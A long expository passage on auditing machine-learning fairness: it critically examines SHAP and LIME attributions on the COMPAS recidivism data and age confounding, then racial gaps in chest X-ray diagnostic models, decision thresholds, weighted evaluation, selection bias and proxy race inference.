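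Black men, on the other hand, are too numerous to be the whole group. ProPublica lists 3,175 African Americans, and about four-fifths of all the defendants are men, so Black men make up far more than 9% of the data. Age is the only other sensitive trait in the search, so the finding is probably about Black men above or below a certain age.

The small differences in error rates could well be noise. If the model is right about 70% of the time, its measured accuracy has a standard error of about 2 percentage points for 555 people, and more than 4 points for a fifth of them, about 111 people. A one-point gap is smaller than either. The separate model would make at most eight more correct predictions among those 111 people. That may be a real gain, but the experiment is worth repeating with the data divided differently.

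Noise is a more serious problem for some of the other results. With the gradient, the program found a group that Chang and colleagues describe as largely Native American males. The group contains 5% of the data, or about 300 people, of whom at most 11 can be Native American. With linear regression, the largest disparity was in the coefficient for being Native American, which Chang and colleagues computed on the held-out fifth of the data. That fifth would contain about two Native Americans.

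### Why prior offences might count for more

If the main pattern is real, the simplest explanation is that these men have more prior offences, just as the young applicants used their cards at night more often. An analyst could test this by comparing members of the group with other defendants who have the same number of prior offences.

Chang and colleagues suggest that police may treat the group differently, which could distort both the count of prior offences and the recorded outcome, a new arrest. As in the earlier example of the heavily patrolled neighbourhood, men whom police watch more closely will have longer records and more new arrests for the same behaviour. Prior offences would then predict arrest especially well, partly because both measure police attention.

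A longer record might also be associated with a larger real increase in offending for these men than for others, perhaps because of something missing from the data, such as how hard it is for them to find work. Or the cause could be age. An older man has had more years to acquire a record, and five offences by age 22 may mean something different from five by age 50. An analyst could check this by repeating the comparison within narrow age bands. Distinguishing the effects of policing from real differences in offending would require other evidence, such as surveys that ask people about crimes they have committed.

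Another fault in the outcome data makes reoffending look more common than it was. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had kept some reoffenders whom its two-year cutoff should have excluded. Bao, Zhou and colleagues, in *It's COMPASlicated*, object more generally that researchers often use these data as a benchmark without accounting for the complexities of criminal justice.

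With so many possible explanations, an analyst may choose the one they expected. To counter this, Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match*, propose that the analyst first write down a hypothesis of the form "if A, then B", and then measure how often B holds among the cases that satisfy A. For the Florida data, A could be "a Black man over 40 with three prior offences" and B could be "prior offences raise the predicted risk by at least 10 points". Running the same test on White men over 40 with three prior offences would show whether the pattern is related to race. The method tests claims about the model's explanations, but it cannot show whether policing causes the pattern.

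Chang and colleagues treat such a pattern as a lead, not as proof of bias. An expert would still have to check for problems such as errors in data collection or measurement.

### ProPublica and the effect of age

An earlier dispute about the same defendants shows how easily age can affect conclusions about race. It concerns the COMPAS score itself, which the company Northpointe calculates from 137 variables with a secret formula. ProPublica reported that the score produced more false positives for Black defendants than for White ones, and that Black defendants had higher scores even after adjustment for age, sex and criminal history. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) argue that the second result is unreliable because ProPublica mishandled age.

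According to Northpointe's documentation, the score before rounding is a weighted sum in which each year of age lowers the risk by the same amount. Rudin and colleagues tested this by plotting scores against age and looking at the lowest score at each age. These scores should belong to people with no criminal history and no other risk factors, so only age should affect them. If the documentation were right, they would lie on a straight line. Instead, the lowest score fell by 0.056 per year until about age 33, 0.032 per year until 50, and 0.021 per year after that.

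The curve matters because Black defendants in these data were younger, with a median age of 27 compared with 33 for White defendants. An analysis that underestimates the extra risk COMPAS assigns to youth may attribute some of it to race. Rudin and colleagues fault ProPublica for assuming a straight line, but ProPublica's published results divide age into three bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45). The bands have a similar weakness because both medians fall in the middle one, where the adjustment treats a 27-year-old and a 33-year-old as the same age. On Rudin and colleagues' curve, the 27-year-old's score is about 0.34 higher.

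Rudin and colleagues then subtracted their estimate of the age effect and tried to predict the rest of the score from criminal history, with and without race. Including race only reduced the typical error of a random forest from 0.533 to 0.524, and the other methods gave similar results. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

In one test, a rule predicted a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and for nobody else. Its false positive rate was about 10 points higher for Black defendants than for White ones, even though it used only age. The gap for COMPAS was larger, so age alone may not explain all of it.

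The argument against ProPublica's adjustment is convincing, but the case that the scores depend only weakly on race is less secure. Rudin and colleagues had no data on the 22 questions about work, education and drug use that are used to compute the scores, and they acknowledge that outsiders cannot check their assumptions about the secret formula. After they subtracted the age effect, criminal history explained surprisingly little of what remained, so the missing questions may matter a lot. Some of them could be proxies for poverty. And if criminal records partly reflect policing, adjusting for them may hide a racial difference.

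The dispute also helps to explain one row of the table above. When Chang and colleagues trained a model to predict the COMPAS score, which runs from 1 to 10, age had an average attribution of 2.35 points in a group that they describe mainly by race. If that group is young, the steep part of the age curve could produce much of that attribution without any direct effect of race.

### Trying another explanation method

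If a pattern comes from the explanation method, a different method may not reproduce it. SHAP and LIME agreed on the top feature in only two of the five rows in the table, both for the Florida defendants, and even in those rows they picked out different groups. The two methods measure different things, so their disagreement does not show that either is wrong, but a pattern that appears with only one of them needs further support.

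Explanations can also be less accurate for some groups than for others, as the simulations in the previous section showed. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured this on four real datasets. They prove a simple result about how such errors distort a comparison. Let B be the model, E the simpler model that explains it, and the gap the average output for group 1 minus the average output for group 0. Then

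gap in E − gap in B = (average of E − B in group 1) − (average of E − B in group 0)

For example, if an explanation overstates young applicants' risk by 2 points and understates older applicants' risk by 1 point, it will show a gap 3 points larger than the model's own.

With LIME, fidelity for the worst-served group was between 0.1 and 21.4 percentage points below average. The largest shortfall was for one of five racial groups, in explanations of a neural network that predicted which law students would pass the bar exam. The worst-served group was not always a minority. In data on criminal defendants, the shortfall was at most 0.9 points, so low fidelity is unlikely to account for large patterns in similar data.

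SHAP had no such gaps when it used all the features, because SHAP values always add up to the model's output. Gaps did appear when the researchers limited SHAP to a subset of the features, which makes explanations easier to read. Even when SHAP values add up correctly, they can divide credit among the features misleadingly, as the comparison of the two versions of SHAP showed.

The gaps seem to depend partly on how much the features reveal about group membership. Balagopalan and colleagues trained models to predict deaths in intensive care from ten features that carried almost no information about sex. In these models, the shortfalls and the differences in fidelity between men and women were at most 0.6 points.

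### Recoding the features and retraining the model

How a dataset records a feature also affects the explanation. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, trained models to predict whether people in Virginia earned more than $50,000, changing only how the data recorded age or race. Grouping ages into bands moved age by as many as 20 places in some people's SHAP rankings. Where age had been the most important feature, it often dropped by three to five places. The grouping affected some age bands more than others, so recoding age could create or remove a pattern in one age group.

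These changes are partly real, because Hwang and colleagues retrained the model for each coding, and a model given only a person's age band has less information to use. But they also found cases where the explanation changed although the model stayed the same. For one person, replacing their exact age with the median of their age band moved age from first place to fifth.

The importance of race was just as sensitive to how the data recorded it. When the data recorded only whether someone was Asian, the average importance of race fell, but it rose among the few people for whom race was still the most important feature. In the Florida data, it would be useful to merge the 11 Native Americans with the category "Other" and run the search again. If the results changed much, those 11 people had too much influence on them.

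Another check is to train a different kind of model that is about equally accurate. When Chang and colleagues replaced their random forest with logistic regression, age and prior offences still had the largest SHAP disparities. The disparity for prior offences was 0.11 with the forest and 0.14 with logistic regression. So these patterns did not depend on the random forest, although the groups compared were very small, about 1% of the data.

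Rudin and colleagues found a less stable dependence on race when they tried to reconstruct the COMPAS score. For every model that used race, they found one without it that was almost as accurate. When similarly accurate models differ in this way, an analyst can say what a particular model does but cannot determine from the data how much race matters.

An analyst can also retrain a model under a fairness constraint and see whether the pattern remains. Anderson and Visweswaran (2025), in *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, did this with the COMPAS data and two medical datasets. They required true and false positive rates to be similar for Black people and everyone else. In the COMPAS data, this reduced the larger of the two gaps from 31–40 points to 3–7 points, depending on the model type. Accuracy fell by one or two points, except for the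 neural network, which lost nine.

They then ranked the features by average SHAP value, ignoring signs, and compared the rankings before and after. The rankings barely changed for logistic regression, with correlations of 0.97 for Black defendants and 0.90 for others. The correlations were 0.72 and 0.87 for the random forest, and 0.80 and 0.70 for the neural network.

Anderson and Visweswaran describe many of these changes as significant, but their test does not support that. It checks whether the two rankings are unrelated, and failing to rule this out is not evidence that they differ. With only nine features, even a correlation of 0.72 can fail a strict test. They also did not retrain the models without the constraint, so some of the reordering could be ordinary variation between training runs. Where a constraint removes a pattern with little loss of accuracy, the pattern was not necessary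 for predicting the recorded outcomes, but those outcomes are still arrests.

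## Comparing like with like in chest X-ray models

In the Florida data, part of the apparent effect of race was an effect of age. Chest X-rays raise the same problem. Two large American datasets, CheXpert from Stanford Hospital and MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital, link images to patients' race, age and diagnoses, so researchers can compare patients who are alike in some of these respects. A single pixel means little, so most of these studies compare the groups' error rates instead of their attributions.

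### Two findings that raised the alarm

Neural networks can tell a patient's self-reported race from a chest X-ray, although radiologists generally cannot. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, reported AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.99 for chest X-rays, and performance stayed high on datasets the networks had not trained on. They also tried to predict race from other facts about the patients, to look for an ordinary explanation.

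| Information used to predict race | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast tissue density | 0.54 |
| Breast tissue density and age | 0.61 |
| Recorded diagnoses | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64 to 0.65 |
| The mammogram itself | 0.81 |
| The chest X-ray itself | Above 0.95 |

A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, so these facts explain little of the networks' success. Holding them constant also made little difference. Among patients of similar body mass, the AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.99, and among patients with no diagnosed disease it was 0.91 to 0.95. The information was also spread across the image, and in most cases the networks did almost as well with one ninth of an X-ray as with the whole.

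Gichoya and colleagues worried that diagnostic models could use race without anyone noticing. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) reported that the internal state of a newer model revealed patients' sex, age and race more accurately than three experienced radiologists could judge them from the same 480 X-rays. But a model that contains this information may not use it to diagnose disease.

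The other finding concerned the diagnoses themselves. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained models on three datasets, and on a combination of them with 707,626 images, to predict diseases and a label called "no finding". A false positive on that label means the model called an ill patient healthy, so they call the false positive rate the underdiagnosis rate. In the Boston data, this rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients with Medicaid. It was higher still for some patients who belonged to more than one of these groups. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than White women.

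The same groups had fewer errors of the opposite kind, in which the model calls a healthy patient ill. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that a model that was simply less accurate for these groups would make more errors of both kinds, so the pattern points to selective underdiagnosis. They suspect that the pattern comes from the data, because doctors also underdiagnose some of these groups.

### Balancing the test patients

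The racial groups also differ in age and in how often their X-rays show disease. In CheXpert, Black patients are on average 5 to 8 years younger than White and Asian patients, and in MIMIC-CXR they are 2 to 5 years younger. In MIMIC-CXR, 38% of Black patients' X-rays are labelled "no finding", compared with 29% for White patients and 31% for Asian patients. Only 16% of Black patients' X-rays show pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), compared with 27% for each of the other two groups.

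Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, tested whether such differences could explain the gaps. They trained a standard neural network on each dataset and set its threshold so that the overall false positive rate was 20%. Then they built new test sets by resampling the original ones so that the three racial groups were equal in size and similar in age and disease prevalence. They did not change the network or its threshold.

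| Label and dataset | White: false positive rate before → after | Asian: before → after | Black: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No finding, CheXpert | 20% → 20% | 20% → 20% | 23% → 20% |
| No finding, MIMIC-CXR | 19% → 20% | 17% → 19% | 25% → 21% |
| Pleural effusion, CheXpert | 21% → 21% | 19% → 21% | 16% → 18% |
| Pleural effusion, MIMIC-CXR | 22% → 22% | 20% → 22% | 15% → 16% |

For "no finding", balancing removed the gap in CheXpert and most of it in MIMIC-CXR. A likely reason is that the network tends to give young patients a high score for "no finding", since young people are usually healthier, and so wrongly classifies more ill patients as healthy in a younger group. This explains the gap but does not remove the harm. The hospitals' actual patient populations are not balanced, so ill Black patients there would still be more likely to get a false all-clear.

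For pleural effusion, much of the gap remained after balancing. In CheXpert, the network detected 72% of effusions in Black patients, 78% in White patients and 80% in Asian patients. Glocker and colleagues conclude that the models are worse at detecting effusion in Black patients. Their figures support this for CheXpert, where the AUROC after balancing was 0.85 for Black patients and 0.87 and 0.88 for the other two groups. In MIMIC-CXR, the AUROC was slightly higher for Black patients than for the rest, so the network was at least as good at ranking Black patients with effusion above those without it, and the gap in detection came from the decision threshold.

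They also tested each network on the other hospital's patients. The Black patients' false positive rates for "no finding" were the same as before, at 23% and 25%, even though the two sets of training patients were quite different. This suggests that the test patients matter more than the training data. But the same kind of software extracted the diagnoses in both datasets from radiologists' reports, so both may contain the same errors. As Glocker and colleagues point out, balancing cannot correct wrong labels. If doctors overlook a disease more often in one group, a test set that matches the groups on recorded disease will not match them on actual disease.

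### Does the model use what it encodes?

Glocker and colleagues then asked whether their networks used race. A common test freezes a trained network and fits a new final layer to predict race from its internal state. On CheXpert, the networks trained to detect disease reached AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.80 on this test. But a network trained only on everyday photographs did almost as well (0.77 to 0.79), and one with random internal weights reached 0.67 to 0.75. A positive result is therefore weak evidence of what a network learned from diagnosing disease, and it doesn't show whether the network uses race.

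For comparison, they trained another network to predict disease, sex and race together. It encoded race much more strongly than the disease-only network, with an average AUROC about 0.17 higher, but was no better at detecting disease. Sex, disease and race mostly lay along different main directions of variation in its internal states. They found no strong evidence that the disease-only network used race, but statistical tests showed that its effusion scores differed between Black patients and others. Shortcut testing addresses this question more directly by changing how strongly a model encodes a group.

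The choice of model can also matter after balancing. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2022) examined a general-purpose network trained on more than 800,000 X-rays from India and the United States. They could not alter the network, so they trained small classifiers on its outputs, using the same CheXpert patients and the same kind of balanced test set as for the standard network.

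They measured performance as the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. For the classifiers built on the general-purpose network, performance was 10.7% to 11.6% below the average over all groups on effusion in Black patients, and 6.8% to 7.8% below it on "no finding" in women. These gaps were substantially larger than the standard network's. Since the patients and labels were the same, the models must have caused the additional disparity, but not necessarily through their use of race. The general-purpose network's classifiers were less accurate overall, and less accurate models may fail more often on whichever group has the harder images.

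### How the picture was taken

Besides age and diagnosis, patient groups can differ in how their X-rays were taken. Radiographers usually take a chest X-ray from back to front with the patient standing. If the patient is too ill to stand, they often take it from front to back at the bedside, which makes the heart look larger. *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* (2026) analysed 112,104 X-rays and found that front-to-back images were more likely to have labels such as effusion and an enlarged heart, even after adjustment for other recorded factors. It attributes this to both imaging technique and the patients' condition.

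Gichoya and colleagues had assumed that two of their hospitals took X-rays in the same way regardless of race. William Lotter challenged this assumption in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024). Lotter reduced a racial gap in underdiagnosis by choosing a separate threshold for each X-ray view, according to *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026). This can work if a model gives higher scores on one view and the groups differ in how often they are X-rayed in that view. A hospital can apply these thresholds without knowing a patient's race.

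In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that models recognise race largely from non-biological confounders. They trained a classifier on 15,000 X-rays, selected images that it confidently labelled White or Asian, and used an AI system to describe how the two sets differed. Many differences involved medical devices, such as the position of a catheter or breathing tube, and the "Asian" images looked normal more often.

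The evidence for this is weak. A description of how two sets of images differ does not show which differences the classifier used, and the "White" patients may have been sicker. On a benchmark with known answers, the system's top description was correct only 47% of the time. Gichoya and colleagues' networks also recognised race in patients with no diagnosed disease, so devices and visible illness are very unlikely to be the full explanation.

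### Equal ranking, unequal errors

AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients, while error rates also depend on the threshold. Two groups can therefore have the same AUROC and different error rates. Suppose a model scores five healthy and five ill patients in each of two groups and flags anyone who scores 50 or more.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of healthy patients | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 |
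| Scores of ill patients | 55, 65, 75, 85, 95 | 45, 55, 65, 75, 85 |
| AUROC | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 20% |
| Share of ill patients flagged | 100% | 80% |

Group B's scores are all 10 points lower. Within each group, an ill patient outscores a healthy one in 24 of the 25 possible pairs, so both groups have the same AUROC. But the model raises fewer false alarms and misses more disease in group B. Lowering group B's threshold to 40 would make the error rates equal.

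This also offers another reading of the pattern that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found. More errors in one direction and fewer in the other rule out a model that is merely noisier for one group, but a shift in scores would also produce this pattern. The shift could come from underdiagnosis in the training labels, the groups' ages, or many other causes.

Lotfinia and colleagues tested how common the pattern is. For each of 13 findings, such as pneumonia and effusion, they fitted a simple classifier to the outputs of each of nine publicly available image networks, which gave 117 chest X-ray models. Each model used one threshold for all patients, set to detect 80% of positive cases in a validation set. For each model, they measured the gap between the racial groups with the highest and lowest rates, then redrew the test patients 1,000 times to estimate how large a gap would arise by chance.

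| Patients compared | Models with a significant racial gap in AUROC | Models with a significant racial gap in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both hospitals pooled | 40 | 117 |
| MIMIC-CXR (Boston) only | 0 | 107 |
| CheXpert (Stanford) only | 0 | 54 |
| Same hospital and view | 0 | 102 |
| Same hospital and age band | 0 | 103 |
| Same hospital, view and age band | 0 | 88 |

Each of the last three rows averages the gaps over the hospitals, views and age bands it covers. The pooled comparison of races is misleading because it is also partly a comparison of hospitals. All the Hispanic test patients came from Boston, and about three-quarters of the Asian ones came from Stanford. Within each hospital, the median gap in false positive rates was 12 points in Boston and 6 at Stanford.

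View and age therefore do not account for the whole gap in false positives. But the 88 models in the last row do not necessarily put the same group at a disadvantage in every age band, because the groups with the highest and lowest rates can change from one band to the next. In Boston, the group with the lowest false positive rate in most models was Hispanic patients in each age band below 80 and Black patients among those aged 80 or over.

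When a model has a low false positive rate for a group of patients, it may also miss more of that group's disease. Among patients under 40 in Boston, the typical model had a false positive rate of 13% for Hispanic patients and 28% for White patients. It detected the finding in 50% of the Hispanic patients' images that had it and 70% of the White patients'. Across all Boston patients, the group with the lowest false positive rate also had the lowest detection rate in 60 of the 117 models. If the two rates were unrelated, this would happen in about 29.

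The zeros in the AUROC column do not rule out racial gaps, because the test could have missed them. In Boston, the median racial gap in AUROC was 0.060, but a gap had to exceed about 0.082 to be distinguishable from chance. With hospital, view and age band all fixed, a gap had to exceed 0.143. Lotfinia and colleagues accept that they have not shown equal ranking performance across races. Within hospitals, 64 of the models did rank patients significantly less well in some age bands than in others.

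The insurance analysis shows that adjustment can remove a misleading link but also weaken the test. Within hospitals, 116 models had significantly different false positive rates for Medicare, Medicaid and private patients. Comparing patients in the same age band reduced that number to 18. Most Medicare patients are over 60, so age probably explains much of the difference. But the median gap fell only from 8.9 to 6.3 points, while the gap expected by chance rose from 2.0 to 5.4 points because the groups were smaller. Some of the gaps that lost significance may still be real.

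Lotfinia and colleagues also trained new networks on racially balanced images, on radiologists' reports without demographic terms, and on reports with each patient's race, sex and age band added. The median gap in false positive rates stayed between 9 and 10 points. With an untrained network, which had random weights, the gap was 9.3 points. The networks' training therefore probably did not cause the gap, but this does not show that the models make no use of race. Glocker and colleagues found that even random weights preserve some information about race, and the final classifier can use it.

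Researchers can also mistake a chance difference for a real gap if they count images instead of patients, because one patient may have many similar X-rays. Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled the race labels among patients, so that any difference between the groups was accidental. A test that treated each image as independent still found a statistically significant difference in false positive rates 52% of the time, compared with the expected 5% for a test that resampled patients and kept each patient's images together.

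They recommend examining the threshold before retraining a model. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues are wary of separate thresholds for each group. Small groups have too few cases to set thresholds accurately, the number of group combinations grows quickly, and self-reported race has unclear boundaries. Thresholds that equalise rates of missed disease may also make false alarm rates less equal. A hospital's decision to change the threshold should also depend on whether the shift in scores reflects a real difference in risk.

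### Gaps in the best possible model

A model can estimate every patient's risk as accurately as the data allow and still have different error rates for different groups. Suppose that, in every group, 20% of patients with a faint shadow on their X-ray have a disease, as do 60% of those with a dense shadow. The best possible model scores them 20% and 60%, and it flags anyone above 50%.

| | Group 1 (100 patients) | Group 2 (100 patients) |
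|---|---|---|
| Faint shadow, not flagged | 16 ill, 64 healthy | 10 ill, 40 healthy |
| Dense shadow, flagged | 12 ill, 8 healthy | 30 ill, 20 healthy |
| False positive rate | 8 of 72 (11%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |
| Share of ill patients flagged | 12 of 28 (43%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| AUROC | 0.66 | 0.71 |

The model gives identical X-rays the same score, and its scores are correct for both groups. The error rates differ because group 2 has more dense shadows, not because the model is biased in the sense used here. More data or a better fit would not remove this difference.

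Pfohl and colleagues proved a general version of this for six simple causal arrangements. In some, the features influence the outcome, as smoking influences cancer, and in others the outcome influences the features, as a disease changes an X-ray. Let X be the recorded features, A the group, Y the outcome and R the model's score. The best possible score is the true risk given the model's inputs, which is E[Y | X], or E[Y | X, A] if the inputs include the group. This score does not guarantee equal performance across groups in any of the six arrangements.

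If the model's input identifies the patient's group, the best possible score guarantees sufficiency, which means that a given score corresponds to the same risk in every group. It does not guarantee separation, which requires scores to have the same distribution across groups among ill patients, and also among healthy patients. Separation would make the error rates equal at any threshold. An analyst who finds unequal error rates should therefore check whether, say, a score of 30% corresponds to a 30% risk in each group. If it does, using a different threshold for each group would mean treating patients with the same risk differently.

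### Weighted evaluation

Pfohl and colleagues recommend supplementing a plain comparison with a weighted one. The analyst picks a control variable V, such as age, and reweights the whole population until its distribution of V matches the group's. The weight for each person is proportional to P(A = a | V), the probability that someone with that value of V belongs to group a. The test statistic is

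Tₐ = (average performance in group a) − (weighted average performance in the whole population)

In the shadow example, half of group 2's patients have dense shadows, compared with 35% of the two groups combined. Reweighting the combined population so that half its patients have dense shadows raises its false positive rate to 33%, the same as group 2's. Tₐ is then zero, so group 2's higher share of patients with dense shadows explains the gap.

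This is a form of conditional independence test. It asks whether the group tells us anything more about the score and the outcome once we know V. The answer depends on the choice of V:

| Control variable V | What a value of Tₐ other than zero suggests |
|---|---|
| The features X, for a model that does not know the group | Patients with the same features have different risks in different groups |
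| The outcome Y | Ill patients, or healthy ones, get different scores in different groups |
| The score R | The same score means different risks in different groups |

The first of these tests can show that the recorded features leave something out. Pfohl and colleagues applied it to American census data, with groups based on race and ethnicity. Differences in the recorded features explained much of the gap in performance when the model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. They generally did not when it predicted whether someone had public health insurance, and giving the model people's race or ethnicity improved those predictions for nearly every group. An unrecorded factor such as savings or disability could be responsible, but the test does not identify it or rule out errors in the records.

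A model that ignores the X-ray and scores patients at random can also pass the test. It treats patients with the same features alike whatever their group, so controlling for shadows in the example above would give a Tₐ of zero for it too. The test shows whether a chosen difference between the groups accounts for a gap, so an analyst must check separately that the model fits each group well.

Controlling for the features is especially difficult with X-rays. The analyst needs patients from different groups with similar features, but an image reveals race so well that there may be hardly any. Pfohl and colleagues show that when features almost determine the group, controlling for them makes the differences in performance disappear regardless of how the data arose, so the result is uninformative. This is a good reason to control for a few chosen factors, as Glocker and Lotfinia did, instead of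 the whole image.

### Patients who never entered the data

These methods can also fail if the data leave out some patients. Suppose that in both groups, 20 of every 100 people with a certain kind of X-ray are ill. The data include everyone in group 1 but miss half of the ill people in group 2, perhaps because they cannot afford a hospital visit. For every 100 such people in group 2, the data then contain 10 who are ill and 80 who are healthy, so the group's risk appears to be 11% instead of 20%.

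A model given the group as an input will learn to score group 2 at 11%. This score looks perfect in the test data because the same people are missing from it. A conditional independence test that controls for the score will detect no problem. One that controls for the features will indicate that the groups have different risks, when their risks are really the same. If the hospital later offers X-rays to everyone, the model will underestimate the risk for group 2 by almost half.

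Whether such selection does harm depends on what determines who enters the data. Pfohl and colleagues show that if selection depends only on the group, or only on the recorded features, the best model for each group remains correct for the whole population. If it depends only on the outcome, the scores become wrong, but a given score still means the same risk in each group. If it depends on both the outcome and the group, as in this example, the same score may mean different risks in different groups. The analyst therefore needs to know how people entered the data, which the data do not show.

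In Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues' Boston data, race and insurance were available only for patients admitted to intensive care, so about 100,000 X-rays lacked this information. Admission depends on how ill a patient is. If doctors also admitted some groups more readily than others, the comparison between races would be between patients who differed in how ill they were.

### Adjusting for the wrong thing

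As with savings in the bank's case, adjusting for view may hide part of the effect under study. If Black patients reach hospital later and sicker, more of them will have their X-rays taken in bed, and view will partly mediate the effect of late care. View may instead depend on something like the hospital's equipment, which also affects the images and differs between the groups for other reasons. In that case view is a confounder, and the analyst should hold it constant.

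The same applies to balancing disease prevalence, since unequal care may make a disease more common in one group. Whether to adjust depends on the question. A developer who wants to know whether a model handles similar patients similarly should compare patients of similar age with similar diseases and X-ray views. A hospital that wants to know whose illness the model will miss needs the unadjusted underdiagnosis rates for its own patients. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues favor the unadjusted rates, arguing that a higher underdiagnosis rate disadvantages a group even if a difference in prevalence explains it.

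### When race is a guess

All these comparisons need to know who belongs to which group. American lenders generally may not ask applicants for their race, except for mortgages, so auditors often infer it from a surname and an address. The standard method combines the two with Bayes' rule:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

The first factor comes from census tables of surnames, and the second is the share of all people of that race who live in the area. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used inferred race in car-loan cases beginning with Ally Bank in 2013, and insurance regulators are now considering similar methods.

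Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, examine audits that treat inferred race as true race. They show that in a regression with race as the only variable, each group's estimated effect becomes a mixture of the true effects, weighted by the true racial makeup of the inferred group.

Suppose that 885 White drivers pay an average of $100 for insurance and 115 Black drivers pay an average of $120. The auditor's method labels 100 drivers as Black, 70 of whom are Black, and 900 as White, 855 of whom are White. It labels 92.5% of the drivers correctly. If its mistakes are unrelated to price, the drivers labelled Black pay 0.7 × $120 + 0.3 × $100 = $114 on average, and those labelled White pay $101. The auditor finds a gap of $13 instead of $20.

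The mistakes are usually related to price, because address influences both the guess and the premium. Suppose everyone the method labels Black lives in a few neighbourhoods where insurance costs $130, and the 45 Black drivers it misses live where insurance is cheaper. If the overall averages for Black and White drivers stay the same, the auditor will now find a gap of about $31. Xin and colleagues linked North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race, to average car insurance premiums by postcode. They found that the errors varied with an area's racial make-up and prosperity, and remained correlated with premiums after they adjusted for other factors. They conclude that inferred race can make a gap look smaller or larger than it is.

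The problem with inferring race from surnames also arises when Shen and colleagues sort X-rays by the race their classifier predicted. The classifier was right about 75% of the time on its validation images, and its most confident predictions may have been skewed towards patients with particular devices or illnesses. Some of the differences they found may therefore reflect which images were easy to classify rather than differences between White and Asian patients.

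### Dividing up the confounding

An analyst with many recorded factors may want to know which of them create the misleading link. *ConfoundingSHAP*, described earlier, uses the Shapley formula to divide the bias in an estimated treatment effect among them. The bias that remains after adjusting for a set S of recorded factors is

b(S) = (difference between treated and untreated people who are alike in S) − (treatment effect after adjusting for every recorded factor)

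Both terms are averages over the same people.

In an invented example, doctors give a cancer drug mostly to the sickest patients, and the death rate is 4 points higher among treated patients than among untreated ones. After adjusting for tumour stage and general health, the drug appears to lower the death rate by 6 points, so the raw comparison is off by 10. Adjusting for tumour stage alone leaves 3 points of bias, and adjusting for general health alone leaves 5. Tumour stage therefore removes 7 points if it is adjusted for first and 5 if second, so its share is the average, 6. General health removes 5 points if first and 3 if second, so its share is 4.

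ConfoundingSHAP differs from ordinary SHAP applied to a model of the drug's effect, which shows which patients benefit more than others. If tumour stage raised the risk of death equally with and without the drug, it would not change the benefit, and ordinary SHAP could attribute nothing to it even though it distorted the raw comparison. ConfoundingSHAP can also reveal confounders whose biases cancel out. If one factor biases the comparison upwards by 5 points and another downwards by 5, the raw comparison looks correct, but in a simple case the method will report shares of +5 and −5. A share of zero is harder to interpret, because a factor's contributions can also cancel when the method averages them.

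The method assumes that the recorded factors include every confounder, that they precede the treatment, and that every kind of patient had some chance of being treated and some chance of going untreated. If the second assumption were broken, the method would treat a mediator as a confounder. For example, if the drug works by shrinking tumours and the data include tumour size after treatment, adjusting for size removes part of the drug's benefit from the estimate, and the method counts the difference as bias.

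An unrecorded confounder also distorts the shares attributed to the recorded ones. Suppose that doctors avoided giving the drug to frail patients but did not record frailty, and that the drug really lowers the death rate by only 2 points. The raw comparison is then off by 6 points, but the method will still divide 10 points between tumour stage and general health. A sensitivity analysis such as the E-value can estimate how strong the confounding by frailty would have to be to change the conclusion, but measuring frailty would be better. Recording whether each patient could stand and why the doctor ordered the image would similarly improve the X-ray studies.

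## Changing how strongly a model encodes a group

Comparing similar patients can show that a model makes more errors for one group, but not that those errors come from information about the group inside the model. Networks trained to read chest X-rays carry such information, and researchers sometimes take this as a sign of bias. In *From Detection to Mitigation*, Mottez, Fay and colleagues (2025) used a simple classifier to predict patients' sex, age and race from a diagnostic network's internal state, with AUROCs of 0.93, 0.82 and 0.77. They also computed SHAP values for the five numbers in the internal state that mattered most for predicting cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. One had opposite effects for men and women, for old and young patients, and for different racial groups. They concluded that the network had learned a bias.

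But neither result shows that the network would make different errors if its internal state contained less information about race or sex. Testing that requires changing the internal state.

### Encoding without use

In a diagnostic network, a feature extractor turns the image into a list of numbers, which is the network's internal state. A final layer then multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Glocker and colleagues point out that a disease score and a race score can use the same numbers and still be unrelated, because the weights differ.

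Suppose the internal state consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, which are independent and have equal variance. The disease score is x₁ + x₂, and the patient's age corresponds to x₁ − x₂. A new final layer with weights of 1 and −1 would predict age perfectly, but age would be uncorrelated with the disease score, because the sum and difference of two such numbers are uncorrelated. An analyst who saw only the perfect age prediction might wrongly conclude that the network uses age to diagnose disease.

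### Training 125 versions of one model

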